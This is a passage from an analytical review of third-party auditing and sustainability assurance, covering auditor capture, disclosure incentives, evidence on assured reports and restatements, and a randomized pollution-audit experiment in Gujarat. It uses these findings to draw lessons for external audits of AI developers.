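The signalling and legitimacy accounts both predict that an audit will raise credibility, so evidence that readers trust audited reports can't be used to choose between them. A better test is whether the developer corrected errors, added hard information or let the auditor examine its weakest claims.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

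Researchers who study sustainability assurance distinguish managerial capture, in which a company's managers control the assurance process, from professional capture, in which assurance providers shape it to serve their own business. *Sustainability assurance and corporate environmental accountability* (2023) describes both occurring together in South Africa, where assurance objectives and scopes were flexible and regulation was weak, and calls this "total capture".

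Financial incentives can affect an audit even if nobody is corrupt. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $2 million from a developer over the coming years and finds a claim it ought to reject. If it rejects the claim, it has a 30% chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $600,000. If it accepts the claim, there is a 5% chance that the error comes out and costs the auditor $5 million in lost reputation, an expected loss of $250,000. An auditor guided only by money would accept the claim. It would reject it if the chance of exposure rose above 12%, or if the developer could not dismiss the auditor.

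Letting a developer choose among auditors weakens an audit even when every auditor is honest. If three auditors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a doubtful claim, a developer that can consult all three privately and publish only the most favorable opinion has a 66% chance of getting an approval to publish.

Reputation limits how lenient an auditor can be, because if it approves everything, its approval soon becomes worthless. But reputation may not be enough. Bertomeu and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Alessandro Lizzeri that a profit-maximizing certifier may make the information it passes on less precise, because this increases demand for certification.

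According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers usually grant access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for future access. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to keep developers from shopping for auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for staff moving between auditors and developers. They also want new ways of paying auditors, an idea researchers have tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

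### Why a good company might say less

A report that admits problems gives critics, plaintiffs and rivals material to use. Lyon and Maxwell recount that activists at the 2002 Earth Summit gave the oil company BP a mock award for greenwash because its advertising stressed its investments in renewable energy. Exxon, a vocal sceptic about climate change, drew less attention from them.

Lyon and Maxwell modeled how the threat of an audit affects what a company discloses. The company has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability r, and its manager learns the outcome of each with probability θ. If the company announces a success while hiding a failure, an activist may audit it and impose a penalty. When the expected penalty is large enough, a company that knows of one success and one failure no longer reports only the success. It reports both if r is below 1/(2 − θ), and neither otherwise.

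With θ = 0.5 the cut-off is about 0.67, so a company that outsiders expect to succeed 80% of the time will "clam up", because it gains little by confirming an expected success and loses a lot by admitting a failure. A company with a poor reputation has less to lose and reports both successes and failures. With θ = 0.9 the cut-off rises to 0.91, and the well-regarded company also reports both, because outsiders no longer accept ignorance as an explanation for silence. Better internal testing and record-keeping could therefore reduce how much an audit discourages disclosure.

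Legal risk can encourage or discourage disclosure. Smith notes that managers may release bad news early because they fear being sued for withholding it. But an auditor's written findings make it harder for a developer to claim later that it did not know about a problem, which gives the developer a reason to keep the auditor away from the problem or never run the test. Companies may also withhold good news. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which better news makes outsiders more likely to act against a company, and the company may disclose only middling results. A developer with an extremely capable model may be in that position, because the result that pleases investors could alarm regulators.

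Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing that follows established practice. They would also let companies publish a shortened audit report while boards and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. This arrangement could make developers more candid with the auditor without making the public report more complete.

### Predicted effects on published reports

The predictions below concern what the developer publishes, compared with what it would have published without the audit.

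| Mechanism | Coverage | Detail | Accuracy | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unravelling: the audit makes claims cheap to check | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Cost threshold: the audit is expensive or slow | Falls among weaker developers | Falls with coverage | No direct effect | Falls for silent developers |
| Exposure of unsupported claims | Holds up if the developer runs missing tests, falls if it deletes | Rises with new tests, falls with vaguer wording | Rises | Rises |
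| Signalling: well-prepared developers buy audits | No change in the text | No change in the text | No change in the text | Rises for audited developers, falls for others |
| Legitimacy: the audit is for appearance | Little change, or more soft information | Little change | Little change | Rises, perhaps more than it should |
| Auditor capture | Little change | Little change | Little change; errors survive | Rises until readers discover the problem |
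| Chilling effect of legal or commercial risk | Falls, especially on bad news | Falls | Unclear; vague statements are harder to prove false | Falls if readers notice the gaps |

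## Company reports with and without outside assurance

Researchers have tested these predictions by scoring the environmental and social reports of companies that bought assurance and companies that did not. Most studies have found higher scores among the assured companies. It is much less clear that assurance is the reason, because companies that choose to buy it might have reported better anyway.

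### Higher scores in Australia and Finland

Moroney and colleagues paired each assured company with a similar one without assurance. *Impact of external assurance on corporate climate change disclosures* (Dutta and Dutta, 2020) describes their sample as 74 observations of Australian listed companies from 2003 to 2007, which makes at most 37 pairs. According to Mian's master's thesis, which compares the methods of such studies, Moroney and colleagues took their items from the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines and scored each from 0 to 6.

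The assured companies scored significantly higher, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, though the gap could still be small. Companies that used accountants scored no differently from companies that used consultants. Perhaps both kinds of assurer improve reports equally, or perhaps neither does and the assured companies were already better reporters. Moroney and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that disclosures improve with experience, so practice could explain the higher scores if the assured companies had been publishing reports for longer.

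Dutta and Dutta followed 37 Finnish listed companies from 2008 to 2015 and had complete data for 228 company-years. They measured disclosure using the score, from 0 to 100, awarded by CDP, an organization that collects climate data from companies by questionnaire. A company earns points for how fully it answers, regardless of its emissions. The average score was 71, and 42% of the company-years had assurance.

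In the main model, reports with outside assurance scored 24 points higher, after controlling for company size, profitability, debt, growth, age of assets, research spending and industry. That difference is about one standard deviation of the scores. Assurance alone accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 11% for all the controls together.

The true effect was probably much smaller, because CDP gives points for verification itself. *2013 CDP Verification* (Rolfe, 2013) put these at 9–13% of that year's disclosure score. If the weights were similar in other years, a company could have gained up to 13 of the 24 points just by having bought assurance, without disclosing anything else new.

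The estimate also falls to 7 points in a later model, where Dutta and Dutta replaced the single industry variable with several industry groups. A general rise in scores is a likelier cause of the fall than industry, since only one of the groups made even a marginally significant difference. Dutta and Dutta list year effects in both models, but the later one has an intercept of −11,787, which would make sense if they entered the calendar year as a number and scores rose by about six points a year. If assurance was spreading at the same time, the main model's estimate of its effect may include part of that rise. CDP was awarding more than 7 points for verification itself, so the later model gives no clear evidence that assured companies disclosed more about anything else.

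Dutta and Dutta cite two other studies with positive results, one of Dutch companies in 2009–2011 and one of 215 large European companies in 2014. The European study used CDP's letter grades, which also reflected performance, and verification accounted for 15–17% of the performance score in 2013. Mian describes a fifth study, which scored companies from 24 countries on whether each item was present and also found that assured companies covered more.

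### A British study that found no difference

Dutta and Dutta wrote that research on the question had converged on a positive effect. The studies they listed did not include *CSR reporting practices and the quality of disclosure* (Michelon, Pilonato and Ricceri, 2015), which reached a different conclusion. That study examined whether UK companies' corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting for 2005 to 2007 was better among companies that published a stand-alone report, bought assurance or followed reporting guidelines.

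Michelon and colleagues thought the amount of disclosure was a poor guide to its quality, so they measured three things: what and how much a company disclosed, what type of information it used, and what approach to social responsibility the text conveyed. One of their measures was density, or how much of the text carries relevant information. Another was accuracy, by which they meant how precisely a company expressed itself, not whether its statements were true.

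On average, companies that used the three practices did not provide better information. Michelon and colleagues interpreted this as symbolic use, in which companies adopt a practice for the impression it makes. The result fits the legitimacy account but does not establish a motive. A company might want a better report but pay for a check too narrow to improve it.

The Australian and British results may differ because their indexes measure different things. Suppose an unassured report has 100 sentences, 50 of them informative, and an assured one has 200 sentences, 90 of them informative. The assured report will probably score higher on an index that counts the items disclosed, because it contains more information. But its density, the share of its sentences that are informative, is 45%, against 50% for the shorter report. A researcher could therefore conclude that assured companies report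 better or worse, depending on whether the index counts items or measures density.

The studies also differed in subject matter, as Moroney and colleagues scored only environmental disclosures, while the British study covered social responsibility as a whole. At least in the United States, assurers check environmental figures more often than social ones, so an environmental index focuses on the part of the report that assurance is most likely to affect. The study periods overlap, so timing is a less likely explanation for the different results than the countries or the indices. Finding no significant difference also doesn't rule out a small one.

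### Who buys assurance

*ESG assurance in the United States* (Gipper, Ross and Shi, 2025) provides the best evidence on who buys assurance. It covers more than 4,000 environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies. The share of companies that published a report rose from 38% in 2010 to 76% in 2020, and the share of all companies that had assurance rose from 16% to 46%. Among companies with a report, the assured share therefore rose from about 42% to 61%.

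Among S&P 500 companies, the decision to buy assurance depended mainly on whether the company had adopted a reporting framework, such as the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, and on what its peers were doing. Company characteristics emphasized by earlier researchers had only a minor effect. But *Determinants and consequences of corporate social responsibility assurance* (2021), a review of 66 studies, found that size, industry and internal governance all matter. These findings are partly compatible, because S&P 500 companies are all large, so size can explain little of the difference between those that buy assurance and those that do not.

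In *What Explains the Rise of ESG Assurance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Shi gives two reasons why frameworks and assurance go together. Frameworks point to detailed measurement standards that an assurer can check figures against. A company that has adopted a framework can also strengthen the signal this sends by hiring an assurer known for competence in that framework.

This makes it hard to treat higher scores as an effect of assurance. Suppose that 80% of assured companies use a framework and 30% of unassured ones do, and that using it adds 20 points to a company's score because the index lists much the same items. Assured companies would then score 10 points higher on average even if assurance had no effect. The Australian index may have this problem because its items come from the Global Reporting Initiative. Suggestively, the one benefit Michelon and colleagues found was for companies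 that followed the initiative's guidelines. They found limited evidence that, among companies that disclosed performance information, those following the guidelines made more balanced, comparable and precise disclosures.

A researcher can limit the comparison to companies that use the same framework, but this may remove part of the effect of assurance. If an assurer persuades a company to adopt the framework, the resulting improvement should count towards that effect. The researcher therefore needs to know whether the company adopted the framework or obtained assurance first, and why.

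Peer effects cause a similar difficulty, because a company that copies its competitors' assurance probably copies their reports too. Gipper and colleagues found that assurance was associated with improvements in disclosure, better ESG ratings and more institutional investors, but a company catching up with its peers could see all three without an assurer's help.

Selection can make assurance look less useful than it is. Dutta (2024), in *Essays on Corporate Environmental Performance and Reporting*, found that Finnish companies with relatively low water use and greenhouse gas emissions tend to buy assurance. But in one model of the Finnish panel, companies with older assets, which Dutta and Dutta treat as a sign of worse environmental performance, disclosed more. If cleaner companies buy assurance while dirtier ones disclose more, assured companies will tend to disclose less for reasons unrelated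 to assurance. Early adoption of frameworks has the opposite effect, and the scores alone don't show which effect is stronger.

### What the assurer is asked to check

Worldwide, 75% of the companies that reported sustainability information in 2024 had assurance on at least some of it, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *ESG assurance practices continue to evolve* (2026). The assured portion can be very small. A bank could pay an assurer to verify its offices' electricity use but not its figures on lending to coal mines, and a researcher would usually still classify the bank as assured.

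S&P 500 companies mostly seek assurance for environmental metrics, especially greenhouse gas emissions, Shi reports on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Employee safety is the main social metric that gets assurance. The number of assured metrics grew over the decade, but companies were also disclosing more, and the proportion with assurance stayed roughly constant in the second half. The vast majority of the assurance was "limited" rather than "reasonable" assurance.

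Companies also choose which greenhouse gas emissions to have assured. They are more likely to have assurance on their own emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy they buy (Scope 2) than on emissions elsewhere in their supply chains and from the use of their products (Scope 3), according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *ESG assurance practices evolving* (2025). Scope 3 is often the largest category and the hardest to measure, and companies may leave it out simply because good data do not exist yet. Mian, citing earlier research by Kolk and Perego, notes that assurers also have reason to prefer checking less of a report, because this limits their liability.

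*Is ESG Assurance a Genuine Signal of Sustainability?* (2025) tests whether companies' choice of which topics to have assured is informative. It covers 598 companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of European listed companies, from 2017 to 2022. The study sorts topics into material and immaterial ones using a published map of which issues are financially important in each of 77 industries, then calculates what share of each company's material and immaterial topics had assurance.

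Companies with assurance on more of their material topics had more green patents and used less energy and water, while those with assurance on more immaterial topics had fewer green patents and used more resources. Comparing only assured and unassured companies would have hidden this, because assured companies used more resources on average. The pattern is consistent with some companies getting assurance on easy topics for appearance. But these are correlations with conduct, not with the quality of the report, and material assurance had no significant relation to carbon dioxide emissions. The materiality map would also class an issue as immaterial if it mattered a great deal to the public but was not financially important to the company.

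Stock analysts' forecasts were more accurate for assured companies, but the accuracy did not depend significantly on which topics the assurer had checked.

Partial scope also weakens comparisons of whole reports. If an assurer checks a fifth of the items and raises the score on each of those by 10 points, the whole report's score rises by only 2 points, which a study of 74 observations could easily miss. Researchers could get a clearer answer by scoring checked and unchecked items separately within the same report, since both come from the same company, staff and framework. The comparison would still be imperfect, because companies may send the assurer the items that are already strongest.

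Readers have to rely on the assurance statement to learn what the assurer did, and these statements often give little detail. *Assurance Statement Practice in Environmental, Social and Sustainability Reporting* (2005) examined statements in reports short-listed for a British and European reporting award, so presumably among the better ones. Mian summarizes two of its criticisms: management hired the assurers and could restrict their work, and the statements mostly addressed management. However, Shi found that statements in the United States increasingly address outsiders.

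*Quality of Independent Assurance Statements in Corporate Governance and Accountability* (Sitompul, Nair and colleagues, 2025) assessed 52 statements from 26 listed companies in Singapore against 23 criteria. Most gave limited or moderate assurance and little detail about method, and much of the wording was standardized and repetitive. Accountants deliberately use standard wording because it makes statements easier to compare. But if the statement for a company with weak records reads like the statement for one with excellent records, outsiders cannot use it to judge how much the assurance was worth.

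### Matching, fixed effects and two-stage models

Researchers have several ways to reduce selection, and a hypothetical case shows where each one fails. A mining company appoints an experienced sustainability director, who rewrites the company's report and hires an assurer in the first year. The report's score rises by 15 points, entirely because of the director.

The Australian study used matching, which removes differences in the characteristics the researcher matches on, typically industry and size. The mining company would be matched with another mining company of similar size. Only one of them has the new director, but the data don't show this, so the researcher attributes the 15 points to assurance. Matching on more characteristics helps only if the data include them, and each addition makes good matches harder to find. Regression with control variables has the same weakness.

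With several years of data, a researcher can compare each company with itself. The model is

Qᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βAᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where Qᵢₜ is the score of company i in year t, and Aᵢₜ is 1 if the company had assurance that year and 0 if not. The company effect αᵢ absorbs everything about the company that stays constant. The year effect λₜ absorbs whatever raises or lowers all scores together, and εᵢₜ is what remains. The estimate of β then comes from companies that gained or dropped assurance during the period. This is a real improvement on matching, but it fails in the mining case because the director arrived in the same year as the assurer. The adoption of a framework can cause the same problem.

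Dutta and Dutta describe their main model as a fixed-effects model, but it probably has no company effects, because it includes an estimate for belonging to a highly polluting industry. Companies rarely change industry, so company effects would normally have absorbed that difference and left nothing to estimate. Without them, the 24 points would come partly from comparing different companies, which a panel is supposed to avoid. Dutta and Dutta also tried using the previous year's assurance and got consistent results, which makes it less likely that a good report simply led to assurance in the same year. But companies tend to keep their assurance, so last year's status mostly identifies the same companies.

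Two-stage selection models are meant to account for differences that the researcher cannot observe. The first stage predicts which companies will buy assurance, and the second uses that prediction to correct the comparison of scores. The correction is convincing only if the researcher has at least one variable that affects whether a company buys assurance but does not otherwise affect the quality of its report, and such variables are hard to find.

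Using the share of a company's competitors that have assurance to estimate the effect of assurance can overstate that effect, because companies may copy their peers' reports as well as their decisions to buy assurance. Suppose that in industries where assurance is common, 60% of companies buy it and the average score is 58, while in other industries 20% buy it and the average is 50. If peers affect scores only through assurance, a difference of 40 percentage points in purchases produced 8 extra points, so the estimated effect per company is 8 / 0.4 = 20 points. But if copying peers' reports accounts for 4 of the 8 points, the true effect is 4 / 0.4 = 10 points, half the estimate.

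The two-stage test in the Finnish study does not solve the problem either. Dutta and Dutta predicted assurance from size, profitability and debt, then replaced assurance in the main model with the part those variables did not explain. That part still contains all the unobserved reasons for buying assurance, including any new directors. The main model already controlled for the same three variables, so the new estimate was almost certain to be close to the original (24.9 points, compared with 24.3).

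### When the law requires assurance

A legal requirement could give better evidence, because it makes companies buy assurance whether or not they have a new director. The comparisons above all predate the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires assurance of sustainability reports. Even the recent European study's data end in 2022, before companies had to report under the directive.

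To use such a law, a researcher would compare companies that had to start buying assurance with companies that already had it. If the first group's average score rose from 50 to 62 after the law and the second group's rose from 65 to 73, the researcher would use the second group's 8-point gain to estimate how much the first group would have improved anyway, for reasons such as better software or more public interest. Subtracting it from the first group's 12-point gain gives an estimated effect of 4 points. This assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the law, which the researcher can partly check by seeing whether their scores moved together before it.

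Laws tend to change several things at once. The European directive also prescribes what companies must report. The climate disclosure rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2024 would likewise have required companies both to publish their carbon emissions and to have the figures assured, as Shi explained to UW News. (Opponents challenged the rule in court within about a week.) New content requirements are likely to raise scores most at companies with poor reports, many of which had no assurance before. Some of the 4 points in the example could therefore come from the reporting rules rather than from assurance.

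A cleaner test would need a law that introduces assurance a year or two after the reporting rules, or one that requires the same report from all companies but assurance only from those above a certain size. With a size threshold, researchers could compare companies just above it with companies just below it. Such a test would measure the effect of assurance on companies that would not have chosen it, which could be larger or smaller than the effect on companies that volunteer.

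## Whether assured reports contain fewer errors

The higher index scores of assured companies are weak evidence of accuracy, because an index does not measure it. To know whether a figure was wrong, researchers would need the company's meter readings, fuel bills and accident logs, which they rarely have. Most have instead counted the figures that companies later corrected.

### What a correction shows

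A company publishes a correction only if an earlier report contained a wrong figure and someone found it and decided to publish the right one. A company that has never published a correction may have made no errors, or it may never have looked for them.

Researchers who study financial reporting often treat a restatement as a sign that the original audit was poor. Those who study sustainability reporting mostly credit the assurer of the later report, who may have found the error. If the same firm assured both reports, a single correction suggests that it missed the error one year and caught it the next.

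Many restatements don't correct errors. *Restatement of CSR Reports* (Pinnuck, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of one that does and one that may not. The mining company Rio Tinto raised its count of new occupational illnesses in 2012 from 13 to 15 after verifying its data. ExxonMobil changed the way it calculated its share of greenhouse gas emissions, which lowered its 2010 figure by 5%, but the old figure may have been correct under the old method. OpenAI's revision of its HealthBench scores corrected an error, but AI developers have no settled practice of publishing such corrections.

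Pinnuck and colleagues read 779 stand-alone reports that 142 of the world's 250 largest companies published between 2006 and 2013. They found that 37% of the reports restated at least one earlier figure, and the share rose from 29% in 2006 to 52% in 2013. For comparison, about 3% of the large US companies in the Fortune 1000 restated their financial statements in 2010.

A typical restated report changed four figures, by an average of about 10%. A few changes were much larger, including one of more than a thousandfold. About a third of the restated reports only corrected errors, another third only changed methods, and most of the rest did both. Of the corrected errors, 56% had made the company look better than it was, which is a modest bias, and large errors were no more likely than small ones to do so. Pinnuck and colleagues think the companies were improving immature data systems, and doubt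 that they had misreported on purpose.

### Assurance goes with more corrections

About 82% of the reports in that sample had some form of assurance. The published averages imply that roughly 40% of the assured reports contained a restatement, compared with 27% of the others. With controls for factors such as industry, country and social performance, the odds of a restatement were 1.9 times as high for assured reports, though this result was only marginally significant. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds raises a 27% chance to about 43%, not 54%.)

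The association came from countries with laws on social or environmental reporting and was practically zero elsewhere. Auditors in countries with these laws may press harder for corrections because they have more reason to fear lawsuits. Assurance was also associated with corrections of errors in social data, such as accident counts, that had made companies look better, but the sample contains too few of these corrections to estimate how strong the link is.

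Ballou and three colleagues summarize their study of a broader group of companies in *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019). Of the 2,339 reports they studied, from 42 countries, about a fifth contained restatements and 36% had assurance. Assured reports had 1.87 times the odds of containing an error correction and 2.35 times the odds of containing an update to methods, definitions or scope. The odds of an error correction were about twice as high when the assurer was an accounting firm as when it was another type of provider. The estimates for errors are rough, since only about 57 reports restated figures purely because of errors.

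One of their cases is more direct evidence than the odds ratios. When the Swiss fragrance company Givaudan corrected its 2014 figures for energy, carbon dioxide and groundwater, it said the accounting firm EY had discovered the errors through its assurance work.

Ballou and colleagues also count method updates as improvements in quality. This is often reasonable, but a company can restate past figures to make current ones look better. The usual carbon accounting rules require a company to adjust its past emissions figures after it buys or sells a business. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026), in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, found that the same company was more likely to restate in years with mergers and less likely in years with divestitures. Adding an acquired factory's emissions to past years hides a jump in emissions, while leaving a sold factory's emissions in those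 years makes emissions appear to fall.

In *Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting*, Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues (2025) compared types of assurer using data from 32 countries. Companies with accounting-firm assurers changed more metrics and corrected more past errors. Assurance from either accounting firms or other assurers was associated with a higher "application level" under the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, which mainly reflects how many of the recommended disclosures a company makes. Bentley-Goode and colleagues infer that other assurers focus on the quantity of disclosure, while accounting firms attend to both quantity and quality. It made little difference whether the accounting firm also audited the company's financial statements.

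Accounting firms' apparent advantage is uncertain, since Pinnuck and colleagues found no difference in restatements between the four largest accounting firms and other assurers. Selection also complicates all of these comparisons, because a company that suspects its figures are inaccurate may hire an assurer for that reason, and would probably have made more corrections anyway.

### Why the length of a study matters

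Suppose two identical companies each make ten errors in every year's draft report. Neither has had an assurer before, so both published last year's report with all ten errors. This year, one company hires an effective assurer.

In the first year, the assurer finds eight of the ten errors in last year's report, and the company publishes eight corrections. The assurer also catches eight of the ten errors in the new draft before publication, which leaves two. In the second year, the assurer finds one of those two. At the other company, the staff find half of the previous year's errors each year without help.

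| | With assurer | Without assurer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first-year report when published | 2 | 10 |
| Corrections published in the first year | 8 | 5 |
| Corrections published in the second year | 1 | 5 |
| Corrections over both years | 9 | 10 |

A researcher would find three more corrections at the assured company by studying only the first year, four fewer by studying only the second, and one fewer by studying both. The assurer's effect on accuracy is the same in all three studies, since the assured company's first-year report had two errors instead of the ten it would have had without assurance. A higher count of corrections is therefore consistent with an effective assurer in its first year, and a lower count is consistent with either the same assurer later or one that never looks for errors.

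Ballou and colleagues report something like the second phase. In their analysis, accounting firms detected errors and prevented them from recurring in later periods, while other assurers did not. But their restatement data come from only two surveys, in 2011 and 2013, which leaves little time to observe a decline.

The longer record in Pinnuck and colleagues is less encouraging. Of the 92 companies that restated, 45 did so in four or more years, and the overall rate was still rising in 2013. If assurers had prevented most errors, corrections would probably have become less common at companies that had used them for years. New metrics and changing methods may have kept causing errors, or assurers may have been better at finding old errors than at preventing new ones.

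### When companies had a new reason to check

One way around the ambiguity is to study a period when companies with and without assurance both had reason to recheck their figures. In March 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked for public comment on climate disclosure, a strong hint that it might make emissions reporting compulsory. *Emissions Restatements after the SEC’s Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025) examines how 439 US public companies then revised the emissions figures they had already given CDP. It counts changes of at least 5% to a company's own direct emissions (Scope 1).

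Public companies restated in 2.6% of company-years before 2021 and in 12.2% from 2021 to 2023. Among private companies, which the Commission does not oversee, the rate rose only from 1.7% to 4.1%.

The restatement rate rose by about 4 percentage points at public companies whose 2020 emissions an outsider had verified, compared with about 10 points at the rest. The difference came from upward corrections, in which a company admits that it emitted more than it had reported. This suggests that the verified companies had fewer understated figures left to correct.

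Aobdia and colleagues found no significant difference in downward corrections between verified and unverified companies. If the verified companies had made fewer upward corrections because they were more confident and did not look as hard for errors, they should have made fewer downward corrections too. Selection is harder to rule out. Companies whose boards oversaw climate issues also made fewer upward corrections, as did companies with high institutional ownership, so the difference may partly arise because companies that were already careful were more likely to get verified.

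### Estimating accuracy without the true figure

In *Carbon Accounting Quality*, Gipper, Sequeira and Shi (2024) estimated how much each company should have emitted, given its industry, production and technology. They used the gap between that estimate and the reported figure as a measure of poor accounting. The Foundation for Auditing Research's *Assurance on Sustainability* (2025) explains that the idea comes from research on company earnings, where unusual accounting adjustments can be a warning sign.

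Suppose the model predicts emissions of 1 million tonnes for a cement company that reports 800,000. An assurer finds that the company left out a kiln emitting 150,000 tonnes, so the company corrects its figure to 950,000. The gap between the predicted and reported figures shrinks from 20% to 5%, and a researcher can calculate this without knowing the company's true emissions.

The measure can mistake correct figures for errors and can also miss real errors. A company with unusually clean kilns might really emit 700,000 tonnes, and the model would treat its correct figure as a large error. The model is also built from companies' reported emissions, so a mistake that a whole industry makes would look normal. Gipper, Sequeira and Shi therefore added two measures from CDP's questionnaire, the uncertainty in the emissions figures and how long a company took to respond. Assurance was associated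 with better results on both, though a slow reply is at best weak evidence of a wrong number.

*New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention* (Gelfand, 2024) reports that assurance improved quality by 26% for Scope 1 and 34% for Scope 2 (emissions from purchased energy) in the main analysis, which covers US companies from 2010 to 2020. These percentages are changes in the model-based measure, so the reduction in actual error could be larger or smaller.

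Selection is a less convincing explanation here than in the studies of index scores. Assurance on one scope was associated with better figures for that scope only. If the improvement had come from something else, such as a capable new sustainability director, the figures for both scopes would probably have improved. More thorough assurance was also associated with a larger improvement.

Gipper, Sequeira and Shi also studied a legal change. An earlier European law, the Non-Financial Reporting Directive, required certain listed companies to publish non-financial reports, and France, Italy and Spain added compulsory assurance. Companies in the other member states had to report without having to buy assurance, so comparing the two groups comes closer to isolating the effect of assurance than the later European directive allows. Carbon accounting improved more in the three countries. Something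 else may have changed there at the same time, but the result does not depend on which companies chose to hire an assurer.

The improvement came partly from companies including emission sources they had previously left out. *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) found that, among listed companies that reported their emissions between 2016 and 2021, those with assurance reported 13.7% higher direct emissions than those without, after controls for revenue, workforce, industry and country. More complete counting could help explain this gap, but so could a tendency for companies with higher emissions to buy assurance, and a comparison between companies can't separate the two.

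### Accuracy apart from coverage

For emissions totals, the evidence that assurance improves accuracy is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it improves coverage. Assurance probably makes those totals more accurate when the assurer has checked them. The results for separate scopes, for more thorough work and for compulsory assurance support this conclusion, but counts of restatements alone would not justify it.

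The benefit of assurance may not extend to related figures that the assurer does not check. *Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions* (2023) tests whether oil and gas companies' breakdowns of their emissions are consistent, and finds no convincing evidence that assured companies' breakdowns were more consistent. The comparison is only descriptive, and some assurers may have checked the totals but not the breakdowns.

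Assurance also seems less effective when a company has a strong motive to mislead. Gipper, Sampson and Shi examined 480 climate controversies between 2012 and 2021. In the four years after a controversy, the companies involved reported lower direct emissions than their model predicted, especially if the companies had not taken costly steps such as investing in cleaner technology. These companies also became more likely to buy assurance, but it reduced the underreporting only if the board also oversaw climate issues.

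All of this research concerns numbers, mostly greenhouse gas emissions that companies calculate under a widely used standard. An assurer can recalculate an emissions total from fuel bills, but it is much harder to check a written judgement, such as a developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate. These studies provide no evidence on whether assurance makes such claims more accurate.

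## Experiments on auditors and on readers of audited reports

Counting corrections measures accuracy only indirectly. A researcher can check an audit of a physical quantity, such as pollution, by measuring it again soon after the auditor has. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They also randomly assigned plants to either the usual kind of audit or a reformed kind, so the selection effect is unlikely to explain differences between the two groups.

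### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the air and wastewater. The auditor reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. These formal safeguards appear to have had little effect. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a full audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

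Duflo and colleagues hired engineers from independent colleges to make unannounced repeat measurements, which they call back-checks, at a sample of these plants. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 56%, so roughly 29 of every 100 readings falsely showed a plant as compliant. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

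The auditors also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the particle limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Plants complying as cheaply as possible would not explain this difference, because the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, which may explain some of the gap. But plants in the reformed group knew the dates too, and there the gap almost disappeared.

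### Changing who picks, pays and checks the auditor

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 of them under the reformed system in 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
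- Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen, but not when.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The table shows approximate results from late in the second year, worked out from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

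| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors in the reformed group still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

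Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain the improvement. Auditors filled in a standard form under both systems, and the share of plants that submitted one did not change significantly, so accuracy rose with little change in coverage.

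About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution in both groups. Plants under the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect is uncertain, because capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

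The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit.

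### Four changes at once

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected them to depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or return some of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the cost of the work would still have reason to skip measurements.

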